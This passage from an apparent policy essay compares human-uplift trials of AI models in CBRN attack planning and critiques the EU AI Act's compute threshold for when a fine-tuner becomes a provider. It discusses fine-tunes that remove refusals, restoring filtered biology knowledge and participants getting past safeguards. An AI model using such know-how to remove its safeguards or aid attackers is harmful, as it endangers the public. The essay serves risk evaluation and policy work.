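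Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The laboratory trial's figure of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it with 4.16 exaggerates the difference between the studies. Chan and colleagues also advise against comparing the estimates directly, because the studies measured such different activities. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so weaker models are unlikely to explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. The need for hands-on skill is a more plausible reason.

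Several results from these trials make it hard to convert a gain on a benchmark into human uplift:

- **People may use only part of a model's ability.** On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.
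- **The alternative can be as good as the model.** On one long virology task, both groups received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%, which the researchers considered similar. They suspect that the paper removed most of the advantage, although mistakes in the instructions and some refusals complicate this result.
- **Refusals may matter less to a person than to an automated test.** Almost 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. A fine-tune that removes refusals could therefore raise a test score by far more than it helps a persistent user.

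A third trial shows that even expert-level advice doesn't guarantee uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who planned hypothetical attacks in four fields. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which people had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

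The specialists judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological field met the test for material uplift. The quality of the advice alone would not have predicted this difference. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the specialists' ratings are predictions about what would have worked.

None of the three trials compares a base model with its fine-tune. Gupta and colleagues came closest when they retested their model after further safety training and an update to its content filter, and found that it no longer exceeded their thresholds. But they changed the model and the filter together, and were trying to lower the model's uplift. All three trials also used the internet without a language model as the baseline, which by late 2026 is a poor description of what an attacker would otherwise use. Reflection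 AI used a more relevant baseline in a small trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3. It found no statistically significant difference, though a trial that small could easily miss a real one.

To measure how much a fine-tune adds to what people can do, researchers would need one group with the fine-tuned model and another with the refusal-free base model. To estimate marginal risk as well, they would need a third group with the best rival. If 6% of people completed a laboratory workflow with the base model and 12% with the fine-tuned one, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had about 76 per group in what they call the largest trial of its kind. Researchers would need fewer people if they measured progress through the steps, but they would then have to judge how much partial progress matters.

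### When a modifier becomes a provider

Regulators cannot wait for a trial of every fine-tune, so they use measures that are easier to observe. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must, among other things, document it, and if the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. A company that modifies somebody else's model may become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give as an indicative criterion that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

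If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute one third of a fixed threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties ordinarily cover only the modification, so the rule is meant to divide responsibility between the original developer and the fine-tuner. But the division is based on computing power, and the changes that use the least computing power can have the largest effect on dangerous capability.

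The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* illustrate the mismatch. Training on a token takes roughly the same computing power in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the longest attempt to restore the biology knowledge the models lacked used about 0.06% of the original computing power (305 million tokens against 550 billion). It would have had to be 600 times as long to reach the Commission's threshold of one third. Removing refusals, the largest step in the ladder, can take even less computing power and would almost certainly not make anyone a provider under that threshold.

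The criterion can also apply to harmless work. A company that trains a model on legal documents in a new language might use more than one third of the original computing power without making the model any better at biology or hacking. The criterion works best for large-scale training, such as a long programme of reinforcement learning. Reflection AI trained Beam this way on about 10,500 processors for four weeks, or roughly 7 million processor-hours. A company that trained another developer's model similarly would be much more likely to become a provider, and might well have added dangerous capability.

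Successive modifications by different companies create the same difficulty as a series of releases. If three companies in turn each train a model further using 30% of the original computing power, none reaches one third alone, but together they have used 90%. A regulator that looks at each modification separately could miss a substantial change in the final model.

Computing power is still a practical criterion because a company can estimate it before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on the choice of test or grader. A rule based on measured capability would need all the baselines in the ladder, and a small company might be unable to establish whether its fine-tune added 6 points or none. The Commission could keep the criterion for large modifications and add a requirement that doesn't depend on computing power. For example, it could require anyone who publishes a version of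 a highly capable model after removing its safeguards or training it on hazardous material to test that version against the original and the best available alternatives. That would cover such changes even when they take little computing power, without imposing the same duties on every company that adapts a model for ordinary work.
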